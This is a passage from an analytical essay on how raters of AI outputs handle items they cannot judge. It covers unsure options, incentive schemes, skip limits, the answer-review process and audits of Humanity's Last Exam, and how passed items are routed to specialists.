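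### Risk, overconfidence and gold items

Double or nothing assumes that raters care only about their average earnings, but many people would rather have a certain 20 cents than a 60% chance of 40. Suppose a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the bonus is worth only twice as much to her. Doubling the bonus then makes it only 1.41 times as valuable to her, and she should answer only when she is more than 71% sure. The project wanted an answer from anyone above 50%, so she would skip items between 50% and 71% that she could usefully have judged.

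Shah and Zhou defend the assumption for crowdwork. Their tasks take a few minutes and pay tens of cents, and workers do tens or hundreds a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. This argument is less convincing for a specialist whose monthly bonus depends on one batch of items. Shah and Zhou also show how to adjust the rule for people who dislike risk. For the square-root rater, each correct gold item would have to quadruple the bonus, from 1.25 cents to 5, 20 and then 80. But the project would need to know how the rater values money, and one formula won't fit a pool of raters who value it differently.

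Overconfidence is a more serious problem. The rule gives a rater a reason to act on her confidence, but it can't make her confidence accurate. At a threshold of one half, a rater who feels 70% sure about a group of items will answer them, even if she is right on only 45%. Each gold item among them reduces her expected bonus by a tenth, but she doesn't know this, and the wrong labels are already in the data. This could easily happen on specialist items, since the medical interns in the last section lost much more accuracy than confidence when the cases became harder.

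Shah and Zhou say it is an idealisation to assume that workers know their exact confidence, which is partly why they ask only for broad levels of it. In their simulations, the skip option still reduced errors when a worker's accuracy varied randomly around her stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. But the simulated workers were about as likely to be too cautious as too confident. Raters who trust fluent answers are too confident on the same items as one another, which the simulations didn't test.

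The rule also needs reliable gold items in the subjects where it is supposed to prevent guessing. If 5% of the answers in a medical key are wrong, a cardiologist who answers every item correctly still has a 14% chance of losing her bonus if she answers three gold items, and a 40% chance if she answers ten. The real error rate may be higher, since the specialists tested in *DeepFact* were wrong on 39% of the hidden test claims. When payments are multiplied, mistakes in the key do the most harm to raters who answer many items, and these are often the most knowledgeable raters.

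A project might avoid this by drawing its gold items only from everyday topics, where answers are easy to confirm. But if a schoolteacher notices that cardiology questions never count towards her bonus, she can guess on them without putting it at risk. The proof assumes that gold items are scattered at random among the others, so any item might be gold. In practice, specialists would have to prepare some gold items in every subject and replace them before raters learned to recognise them.

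Finally, Shah and Zhou limit the rule to questions with exactly one correct answer. It could cover whether a drug is safe for a patient with a mechanical heart valve, but not whether an explanation is clear or how to resolve a legal question on which courts disagree. If the rule were applied to questions like the last two, a rater with a reasonable minority view would lose her bonus for disagreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

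### When an unsure option saves money

Even if every rater passes honestly, the option can waste money, because the project pays for responses that contain no label. Ding and Zhou analysed this trade-off in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016). In their model, raters drawn at random from a large pool choose one of two labels or answer "unsure", and the project combines the labels by majority vote. It pays the same for an "unsure" as for a label.

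Let *μ* be the average accuracy of the pool. Without an unsure option, the number of paid responses needed for a reliable majority grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (2*μ* − 1)²

If only raters with accuracy of at least *T* give labels, and they make up a share *η* of the pool, it grows roughly in proportion to

1 / ((2*T* − 1)² × *η*)

A higher threshold makes each label more informative but reduces the number of people who give one. Which effect is larger depends on how much raters differ. Here are two pools, both with an average accuracy of 60%:

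| Pool | Relative cost without the option | Relative cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of raters are right 90% of the time, the rest 52.5% | 25 | 8 |
| A tenth are right 65% of the time, the rest about 59% | 25 | 111 |

In the first pool, the project pays for four "unsures" for every label it gets, but that label is worth far more than the four labels it gave up. In the second, it pays for nine "unsures" to get a label only slightly better than the rest. These figures compare only the main terms of upper limits on the cost. Other factors in the full limits make the "unsure" option look somewhat less attractive, but they wouldn't reverse either result.

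Ding and Zhou's general result is that the saving grows with the spread of ability in the pool, and their recommended threshold does too. They tested this on artificial data with an average accuracy of 52%, using pools with a small, a medium and a large spread. Their formula gives thresholds of about 0.68, 0.73 and 0.79 for these pools. The unsure option did better than simple majority voting in all three, and its advantage was largest where ability varied most.

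For AI evaluation, this suggests offering the option when a cardiology answer goes to a mixed pool that includes some cardiologists. If every rater is a schoolteacher, the money would be better spent routing the item to a different pool. The model doesn't quite match this situation, because it gives each rater the same ability on every item, whereas real raters know some subjects and not others. The comparison still works if the project makes it separately for each subject.

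The two formulas also assume that the project knows which raters are accurate, but with a real unsure button it has to rely on the raters' confidence. Ding and Zhou therefore add a short test with known answers and admit only raters who get every answer right. They also assume that confidence and ability tend to go together. One test item was enough in their simulations, which involved no real raters. So the theory supports combining an unsure option with a qualification test, but it can't show how people would use the button.

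Ding and Zhou acknowledge that equal pay for labels and "unsures" might lead people to choose "unsure" every time. One alternative they suggest is to pay 1 for a label that agrees with the final majority, 0 for one that doesn't, and *T* for "unsure". This scheme needs no gold items, which makes it attractive in specialist fields, but it works badly when raters tend to make errors in the same direction. In the earlier worked example, a majority of three non-specialists accepted 78% of wrong but fluent answers. If a cardiologist's pay depended on agreeing with such a majority, she would earn nothing for 78% of the wrong answers she correctly rejected. She would earn more by accepting wrong answers, or by choosing "unsure" when she knows they are wrong.

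### Unpaid volunteers and "I don't know"

Volunteers have no earnings to protect, so researchers can use them to study whether raters overuse the option when pay is not a factor. Between February and June 2017, Torre and colleagues showed 94 volunteers 31 images of the Gowanus Canal, a heavily polluted waterway in Brooklyn. They had five seconds to decide whether an object in each image, such as a piece of garbage or a bird, threatened the environment. They could answer "threat", "no threat" or "I don't know".

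On average, the volunteers chose "I don't know" for 10.6% of the images and ran out of time on another 13.6%. The highest share choosing "I don't know" on any one image was 35.1%. Having the option clearly didn't stop these volunteers from working. Some who ran out of time may also have been unsure, and a skip rate that left out timeouts would have missed more than half of the unanswered images.

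The volunteers also tended to use the button where they were likely to make mistakes. They labelled objects as threats too readily, using "threat" for 60.6% of their labels although only 35.5% of the images showed one. Only 14.8% of the images on which they chose "I don't know" showed a threat, so they mostly passed on harmless objects, which they were worse at recognising. Counting passes and timeouts in the totals, 38.7% of their answers on harmless objects were right and 31.6% were wrong, compared with 71.8% and 13.7% on real threats.

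Torre and colleagues then ran simulations to test whether these passes could improve the final labels. The simulated system drew five images for each volunteer and kept collecting labels for an image until people agreed closely enough. It measured agreement by entropy, which was 0 if everyone gave the same response and 1 if responses were split evenly among the options. The researchers compared three ways of treating "I don't know": ignoring it, counting it as a third response, or replacing it at random with "threat" or "no threat" to imitate people who had to choose.

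Counting "I don't know" as a third response made the labels more accurate when the system required close agreement (an entropy below 0.5), but the system then finished fewer images. Suppose three volunteers say "threat" and three say "I don't know". If the system ignores the "I don't know" responses, the entropy is 0 and it accepts "threat" as unanimous. If it counts them, the entropy is 0.63 and it asks more people.

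When the system accepted weaker agreement, counting the passes made the labels less accurate. Suppose two people say "threat", one says "no threat" and six say "I don't know". The entropy is 0.77 with the passes and 0.92 without them. At a limit of 0.8, a system that counts the passes would stop and accept "threat" on a vote of two to one, because the six matching passes count as agreement. Torre and colleagues suggest setting a strict limit, or separately checking that people agree on the labels that matter.

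Random replacement gave almost the same accuracy as ignoring the passes. This doesn't show what would happen if a project removed the pass button, since all 94 volunteers had it. People who had to choose might have tried harder, as Torre and colleagues acknowledge, or might have chosen "threat" as readily as they did elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that passes contain useful information and that these volunteers didn't abuse the option, but weak evidence about how much the option improved their labels.

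### Whether "don't know" hides knowledge

Volunteers might also say "I don't know" when they have a fairly good idea of the answer. Political scientists have studied this with political quizzes. Luskin and Bullock randomly varied the questions' wording about "don't know" answers, and found little sign that people who gave those answers had hidden knowledge. Sturgis and colleagues asked people who had said "don't know" to guess anyway, and their guesses were no better than chance. If raters behave the same way, forcing them to answer would mostly add guesses to the data.

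But when Brown and Pope repeated the wording experiment, the results were different on Mechanical Turk. This matters because many raters of AI systems work under similar conditions. Shah and Zhou, for example, admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. They also told workers who had a skip option that leaving any question blank would get their work rejected. People who have passed many such checks have learned to read instructions closely and do what the requester seems to want. They may choose "don't know" when the instructions encourage it, even if they could make a good guess, and may guess when the requester seems to regard "don't know" as a lack of effort.

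Passing rates on such platforms may therefore depend heavily on the wording, and a pass doesn't prove that the rater knew nothing. A project can test this by asking for a provisional label after each pass. Comparing the accuracy of those labels with chance shows only whether raters know anything at all, which was the political scientists' question. A rater can know something and still be right to pass. If her provisional labels on two-way items are right 65% of the time, she does better than chance but should still pass under a threshold of 0.80.

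### Skip limits and productivity targets

Some commercial labelling tools limit skipping. Kaya Tasks, for example, allows five skips a day. A daily limit prevents the worst overuse, but it is the same whatever items the rater receives. A schoolteacher who gets eight answers about heart drugs in a day has to guess on at least three. She may also guess on the early ones to save her skips for harder items. On a day with no specialist items, the same limit lets her skip five she could easily have judged. A project could instead compare skip rates within each subject and check a sample of a rater's skipped items when that rater's rate is unusually high.

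Evidence of how raters respond to a written limit comes mainly from workers' own accounts, and it is mixed. The annotator in *Making Data Work Count*, for instance, was advised to skip items so that accuracy wouldn't drop. When managers penalise errors but not skips, a worker can protect her record by skipping anything doubtful, including items she would probably get right.

Time pressure can instead push raters to guess. Many of the data workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity complained of it, as did some Gemini raters, though these reports don't measure how often people guessed as a result. Suppose a rater has a target of 20 labels an hour, or three minutes per item. She reads an answer about blood thinners for two minutes and realises that she can't judge it. Guessing would put her a minute ahead of schedule, while skipping would put her two minutes behind if skips don't count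 towards her target.

Raters who could lose their jobs for missing a target have an incentive to guess rather than pass, even if they are paid by the hour. The project can remove this incentive by counting a pass with a valid reason as a finished item. Raters could then reach the target by passing on easy items, so managers would still need to check some passes, preferably by reviewing the provisional labels.

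## Humanity's Last Exam: reviewers who did not have to check the answer

A rater who can't judge an item usually has to guess or skip it. The rules for Humanity's Last Exam also let reviewers score a question without checking whether its answer was right. The scores don't show how often reviewers did this.

The exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, from algebra to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, organised it. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest have a short exact answer, so another AI model can mark a model's answers against the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for reviewers, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can see what a reviewer's score meant.

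### How a question got into the exam

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They submitted each question with its answer and a detailed solution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

Before submitting a question, a contributor had to show that leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, failed it. All the models had to fail an exact-answer question, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right. GPT-4o graded each model's answer by comparing it with the contributor's.

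Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, according to the version of the paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in Nature in 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers. About 6,000 of those became candidates, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

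The reviewers all had a graduate degree, such as a master's, a doctorate or a law degree, and chose submissions in their own field. This is a sensible way to match questions to reviewers, and it also let them pick another question when they couldn't judge one. But the instructions asked them to prioritize questions with no reviews yet, which probably included some that other reviewers had avoided because they couldn't judge them.

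### What reviewers had to check

In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers were instructed to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", but it was "okay" if they lacked the knowledge to do so or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. The estimated average time in the instructions was three to five minutes per review.

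The same instructions told reviewers to mark a question "Unsure" if the person submitting it seemed suspicious, or if the reviewer was "not convinced their answer is right". The scoring guide also listed "Unsure" for reviewers who couldn't tell whether the question fitted the guidelines.

These rules overlap. A reviewer who can't check an answer has some reason to be unconvinced by it, so she could mark it "Unsure". She also has permission to leave it unchecked and give the question a score. Two conscientious reviewers in the same position could therefore respond differently:

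| The reviewer's view of the answer | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| She worked it out and agrees | A score |
| It looks plausible, but she can't check it, or not in five minutes | A score or "Unsure" |
| She suspects that it is wrong | "Unsure" |
| She has no doubts about it, but isn't sure the question fits the guidelines | "Unsure" |

An organiser who sees a high score can't tell whether the reviewer confirmed the answer or just found it plausible. An "Unsure" without a comment is as hard to interpret as a skip without a reason.

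The instructions did ask reviewers to double-check that the models had got the question wrong, because the software sometimes failed to recognise a matching answer. This check confirms that the models' answers differed from the contributor's, but it doesn't show which was right.

### How an unchecked answer could get a high score

First-round scores ran from 0 to 5. A question earned a 4, or "Great", if it required graduate-level knowledge or was sufficiently challenging. A 3 meant the question was challenging enough but less advanced, and lower scores went to questions that needed revision, were too easy or were out of scope. None of these descriptions covers whether the answer is correct.

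One question in the exam asks how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. The contributor's solution cites the American standard for preparing sterile drugs and explains why "immediately" would be a different answer. FutureHouse, a research organisation that later audited part of the exam, concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that the right answer for an ampoule is "immediately", and an independent expert agreed.

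Suppose a reviewer with a doctorate in pharmacology had picked this question. She could see that it is precise, has a single answer and comes with a solution that cites an authority. Unless she had worked with sterile preparations, she might not know that the standard treats ampoules and vials differently, and finding the passage that says so could take more than five minutes. She could give the question a 4 while following every instruction.

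Her doctorate is in the right field but doesn't cover the question. This must have been common, because the organisers wanted questions on highly specific topics. Another question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An ecologist can tell that the question is hard and has a numerical answer, but few ecologists would know the number.

In the second round, organisers worked with reviewers whose earlier feedback had been especially thorough. These reviewers saw each question with its first-round feedback and scored the question from 0 to 6. A 5 meant that the question belonged in the exam, and according to the guide, such questions usually had a 3 from the first round. A 6 was for the top questions in a category, which usually had a 4 or 5. So a question that had earned a 4 for difficulty reached the second round with a score typical of the top questions,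 even if nobody had checked its answer. The second-round guide had no instruction to check the answer either.

In the second round, reviewers who were unsure could still escalate a question by giving it a 1 ("Not sure") and writing a comment, which sent it to an organiser. But the same score also covered questions that needed major revisions. It was only one step above "Discard", which might have discouraged reviewers from using it when they liked a question and only doubted their own ability to check it. The organiser had the authority to decide, but wouldn't necessarily know more about the subject than the reviewer.

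Phan and colleagues don't say how many questions reviewers marked "Unsure" or "Not sure", or how many of those entered the exam. They acknowledge the limits of the review. After releasing the exam, they offered rewards for reports of major errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse researchers Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse builds AI systems that search scientific literature. In *Automating Literature Research* (2025), it described itself as a San Francisco non-profit funded mainly by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

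*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports a review of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The review used Crow, a FutureHouse system that searches papers and answers questions from them, and independent subject experts to compare each answer and its solution with published evidence. It found that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. The literature supported about half, and the remaining fifth or so depended on how one interpreted the question.

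If the 29% applies to all 321 questions, about 93 have a doubtful answer. That is under 4% of the exam, so the audit doesn't show that 29% of the whole exam is wrong. The margin also looks too small, because an ordinary 95% interval for a share of 29% among 321 questions is about five points either way, without counting any mistakes by Crow or the experts.

The evidence that FutureHouse's tool is reliable comes largely from FutureHouse. Crow uses PaperQA2, which Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported to match or exceed subject experts at literature research. Laurent and White, who worked on the audit, also co-wrote that paper. This makes the audit's outside experts important, because an AI tool can misread a paper or miss the one that supports an answer.

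FutureHouse also had something to gain. It released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. Edison Scientific has since ranked its own literature agent first on that set. Questions that a literature-searching system helped to validate may suit other systems of that kind, so a high score is weaker evidence of general ability in chemistry or biology.

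The examples also differ in strength. The objection to the ampoule answer is specific, and anyone with access to the standard can check it. The auditors made an equally strong case against a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only about five atoms of it. Predictions suggest it would be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it.

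A question about snakeflies is less clear. It asks which foods observers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. The auditors found records of nectar-feeding in related insects but not in snakeflies. Finding no support for an answer is weaker evidence against it than finding a contradiction. The contributor points out in the solution that three of the other foods come from species native to New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly. A well-informed test-taker might therefore choose nectar by elimination, even without having seen a record of snakeflies eating it.

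FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers built the exam. Contributors had to write questions that models would fail, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse argued that this produced trick questions that eventually confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

### The benchmark authors' reply

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, reporting that they had run two audits before releasing the exam, each of 200 questions, with expert reviewers from leading American universities. When a reviewer disagreed with an answer, the contributor could reply. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, then audited a new sample. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions, or about 385 of the 2,500. If this estimate rests on the second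 sample alone, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a new review of its biology, chemistry and health questions, commissioned in response to FutureHouse. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count as disagreement.

Most of the difference between 18% and 29% can therefore come from how one counts objections. If a single dissenter is enough, the authors' figure is only four points below FutureHouse's, which is within the margin of error, and the two groups didn't review exactly the same questions. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers because one sometimes knew of a decisive source, such as a paper several decades old, that the others had missed.

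This is a good reason for discussion, but it doesn't mean the majority is right. If only one reviewer knows the decisive paper, she may be the only one who knows that the answer key is wrong. The contributor who replied to her also had a stake in the outcome, because the question had earned them co-authorship and perhaps a prize.

The authors also argue in their defence that some contributors drew on their own unpublished experiments, so a reviewer might not be able to confirm their answers from the literature. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which need not be perfect. This second point might help defend the snakefly question, although that question asks what observers have recorded.

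The first point is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Reviewers cannot check an answer that only the contributor's laboratory can confirm, even if it is true. A record that separated checked answers from unchecked ones would list such an answer as unchecked until someone else repeated the experiment.

Phan and colleagues use the word "disagreement" rather than "error", and cite research showing that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. But even a 15.4% disagreement rate matters for scores, because if every disputed answer were wrong, a model that answered the whole exam correctly would score only about 85%.

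### What HLE-Verified changed

A larger re-examination, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models. They recruited outside experts through two suppliers and had in-house specialists make the final decisions. The outside experts were mostly researchers who had a master's or doctorate or worked at that level.

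In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then dropped any question unless they had positive reasons to accept both the question and its answer, even if nobody had found a fault.

In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The result was three groups:

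| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions corrected only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score, and others repaired notation, so these figures don't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. For most of the models tested, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. This implies that Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

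The 689 uncertain questions are the closest thing in this case to a proper record of skipped items. Each is labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. A question can be uncertain because experts disagree, because it depends on an unusual assumption or an outside reference, or because the project lacked the right knowledge. The "Unsure" mark from the original review included none of this. With the labels, someone who later recruits a specialist in sterile preparations can find the questions to show her.

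The size of the uncertain group partly reflects what Zhai and colleagues could check. They limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could reproduce answers most reliably. Among questions that didn't pass the first stage, only about 4% of the answers in mathematics and 3% in biology and medicine remained uncertain, compared with between two-thirds and three-quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. These shares don't show that the humanities questions were the worst.

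### How the revision changed model scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after revision. The table shows the percentage answered correctly in the whole set and among the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
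| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The revision raised every model's score on the whole set by about 8 to 11.5 points. It broke one tie but otherwise left the order unchanged. Some gaps shrank, however. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 5.1 points before the revision and by 1.8 afterwards. The original exam was good enough to show which model came first, but it was misleading about how far apart the models were.

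Alibaba was checking an exam used to test its own model, Qwen, but the table shows no sign that it favoured Qwen. Qwen gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models gained more.

A more serious concern is that AI models helped with the revision. The models supplied trial answers and suggested some corrections, but experts made the decisions. If several models share a misconception and an expert accepts it, the new key will be wrong and the models' scores will rise. Some of the gain could be false, and there is no way to tell from the experiment how much. The examples in the paper suggest that many corrections were sound. In one, the original key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor nerve palsy in the wrong part of the brainstem, and the revised key places it in the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies.

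### How much of the error comes from the review rule

No published experiment separates the causes, but the numbers make some explanations more plausible than others.

The requirement that models fail probably explains many of the wrong answer keys. A question with a wrong key tends to pass this test, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. This could happen even if every contributor was honest.

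The real effect was probably smaller, because many attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question, and a wrong key sometimes matches a mistake that the models also make. But one of the errors that Zhai and colleagues corrected fits the pattern well. A computer science question described a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model checks it, and asked how often the target would accept the draft's suggestions if the two models were identical. The theoretical answer is always, but the original key was less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, which helped the question get into the exam.

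The prizes' effect is harder to judge. They gave contributors a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models failed, but only 550 questions could win money. Co-authorship was open to everyone with an accepted question and may have mattered more. Phan and colleagues treated a contributor's low acceptance rate as a warning sign when looking for imprecise questions, so some people apparently submitted many weak ones. A comparison of error rates between prize-winning and other questions would help, but none has appeared. Even without prizes, testing questions against models would have favoured those with wrong answer keys.

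Real scientific dispute accounts for part of the disagreement. Humanity's Last Exam reports a review of biology, chemistry and health in which the share of questions with at least one objection fell from 25% to 18% after discussion, so more than a quarter of the questions objected to were cleared by discussion. FutureHouse had already put questions that depend on interpretation in a separate group, so its 29% should include fewer of them. When Zhai and colleagues classified the faulty answers they had repaired in biology and medicine, 97% were simply incorrect. That figure understates the role of dispute, because questions on which experts couldn't agree went into the uncertain group.

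The review rule let existing wrong answers through. The later audits did roughly the check that reviewers had been excused from, and auditors still objected to 15% to 18% of answers after discussion. That is a reasonable guess at the most that full checking could have removed, though in practice it would have removed less because specialists miss errors too. The five-minute limit doesn't fully explain the missed errors. A neurologist could have spotted the misplaced nerve palsy in a minute, so that question probably went to a reviewer who lacked the relevant knowledge or didn't look closely at the answer.

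The organisers had good reason not to demand a full check of all 13,000 submissions, which would have taken 26,000 hours at two hours each. They could have checked only the 2,500 questions they meant to publish. That would have taken 5,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $500,000, as much as the entire prize pool. At $200 per question and an error rate of 15.4%, the check pays for itself if a wrong answer key costs more than about $1,300, assuming the specialist catches every error.

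It would have taken less work to ask each reviewer to mark the answer separately as "checked and right", "checked and wrong" or "could not check". The pharmacologist could then have kept her 4 for difficulty and still recorded that nobody had confirmed the one-hour limit. The organisers could have assigned their specialists to the finalists that no reviewer had marked "checked and right". They may already have some of the evidence needed to estimate the benefit, because they could compare audit results for questions with and without an "Unsure".

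## What happens to the items that raters pass on

An "Unsure" mark is useful only if the project then finds someone who can decide the item. Some items will still be undecided when the project ends, and how the project counts them can change the score.

### Another rater, a specialist or a panel

The simplest route is to return the item to the pool and let the next rater try. Suppose one rater in ten can judge cardiology answers. On average, nine others will open the item before it reaches someone who can. If each reads for two minutes and earns $36 an hour, those nine readings cost $10.80, more than the $9 specialist in the earlier examples. Any of the nine might also guess, and the item would then leave the queue with a bad label. Reassignment makes more sense when most of the pool could judge the item, for instance when the first rater just ran out of time.

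A single specialist is enough for most other items. If three specialists are each wrong on 5% of items with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of a panel of all three is wrong on only 0.7%. The panel costs $18 more than one specialist, so it pays for itself only if a wrong label costs more than about $420. It's cheaper to ask two specialists first and call in a third only when they disagree, which would happen on 9.5% of items. This gives the same final labels and lowers the break-even point to about $230. At these prices, a panel may be worth it for an answer key but rarely for a single grade.

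Panel members should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. Otherwise the most forceful member may decide for everyone, as reportedly happened in the Gemini raters' consensus meetings.

### What to send with the item

If a schoolteacher rating an answer passes it to a cardiologist marked only "needs review", the cardiologist has to read the whole answer and work out why the teacher couldn't rate it. The teacher already knows most of this and could write it down in under a minute.

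| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for passing | No medical knowledge | Shows that the item needs a specialist, not a repair |
| Open aspect | Whether apixaban is the right drug | The cardiologist can ignore clarity and format |
| Expertise needed | Cardiologist who knows about mechanical heart valves | Keeps the item away from a dermatologist |
| Evidence consulted | Searched for five minutes, found one page on irregular heartbeat that doesn't mention valves | Saves the cardiologist from repeating the search |
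| Provisional label | "Correct" | The software stores it and hides it, so that managers can later check whether raters pass too often |

The evidence field should say what the rater searched for as well as what she found. Specialists need to be able to tell "I found a guideline that contradicts this" from "I found nothing."

### Three groups of judges on the same medical answers

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared the factual errors that ordinary annotators, medical experts and fact-checkers found in the same chatbot answers. Three AI models had written 541 answers to questions patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of the answers, the model was prompted to insert a factual error.

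Twenty first-pass annotators read the answers section by section and marked errors. Eight were medical experts, six were students training for medical professions and six were AI researchers. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections. At least two annotators read each of these, and all who read it judged that it made a claim. GPT-5 then checked the same sections.

Cecil and Freedman sent 834 of these sections to adjudicators. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had reported an error in 389. Another 35 came from answers with a deliberately inserted error that nobody had found, and in the last eight only the annotators had seen an error. At least one medical expert and one fact-checker judged each section. The medical experts, who earned $130 an hour, answered from what they knew, while the fact-checkers, who earned $30 an hour, had to look for a source.

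| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections without an error | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which two or more adjudicators disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Share of errors that an individual first-pass annotator had found | 21% | 20% |
| Share of errors that GPT-5 had found | 71% | 80% |

A first-pass annotator had missed about four in five errors, whichever group set the reference labels. The missed errors also lowered GPT-5's measured accuracy. Before adjudication, the annotators had unanimously reported an error in only six sections. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct according to the unanimous labels, compared with 90% according to the adjudicated labels. The adjudicated labels gave GPT-5 an advantage because its own reports helped decide which sections went to adjudicators, but fresh runs of the same model still found 67% and 74%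 of the errors.

None of the 834 sections was sent to an adjudicator at an annotator's request. Annotators could mark a whole answer "I can't assess" if about ten minutes of searching turned up no reasonable source, but they had judged the sections with missed errors to be fine. A pass option can't catch mistakes that raters don't suspect, so a project also needs another way to find items for specialists, such as looking for disagreements, using an AI checker or checking items at random.

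The medical experts among the first-pass annotators found only 12% of the errors when medical adjudicators set the reference, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on memory. This probably explains some of the difference, although the groups also read different sets of sections.

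Some of the missed errors were outside the annotators' task. Their instructions said they didn't need to verify references, whereas the medical adjudicators learned that a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. Comments about citations came up in 21% of the sections where the medical experts found an error. But nobody adjudicated a random sample of the sections that all the annotators and GPT-5 had accepted, so those sections may contain more errors.

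The adjudicators often disagreed with each other too. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and disagreed on 22 (19%). Two fact-checkers judged 203 and disagreed on 66 (33%). These counts are low mainly because most sections had only one adjudicator of each kind. At the same rates, a second opinion on all 834 sections would have produced about 160 disagreements among the medical experts and 270 among the fact-checkers. A single specialist's decision is usually the best label available, but it should be recorded as one person's judgment.

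### Whether the specialist should see earlier verdicts

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section and then read the comments on it from annotators or GPT-5. If they had found no error, or had said they would need to do research, they judged the section again. They reported an error straight away in 65% of their judgements, and only after reading the comments in another 20%.

The comments sometimes corrected mistakes. One chatbot answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A medical expert accepted this at first, but then agreed with GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't typically cause greasy stools.

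But the rise of 20 points probably overstates how much the experts learned. The second question asked for their view "Assuming the comments are correct". In 12% of judgements, the experts had first said that they couldn't decide without research. After reading the comments, they judged almost all of these to be errors, although they had done no research. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could unduly influence the experts. The first judgement wasn't fully independent either, because the question mentioned that some reviewers had noticed issues, and the experts could go back and change their answers.

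A project can get most of the benefit of showing a specialist the earlier comments, with less risk that they sway her, if she first judges the item without seeing them or any label. The software locks that judgement. She then reads the comments and says whether she has changed her mind and why. The project keeps both judgements, using the locked one to measure how often specialists and raters agree and usually the second as the final label.

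When a rater passes on an item because she doesn't know enough to judge it, her provisional label contains little information, so the specialist loses almost nothing by not seeing it. If two competent raters disagree, their arguments are worth reading, but the specialist should see them after making her own first judgement.

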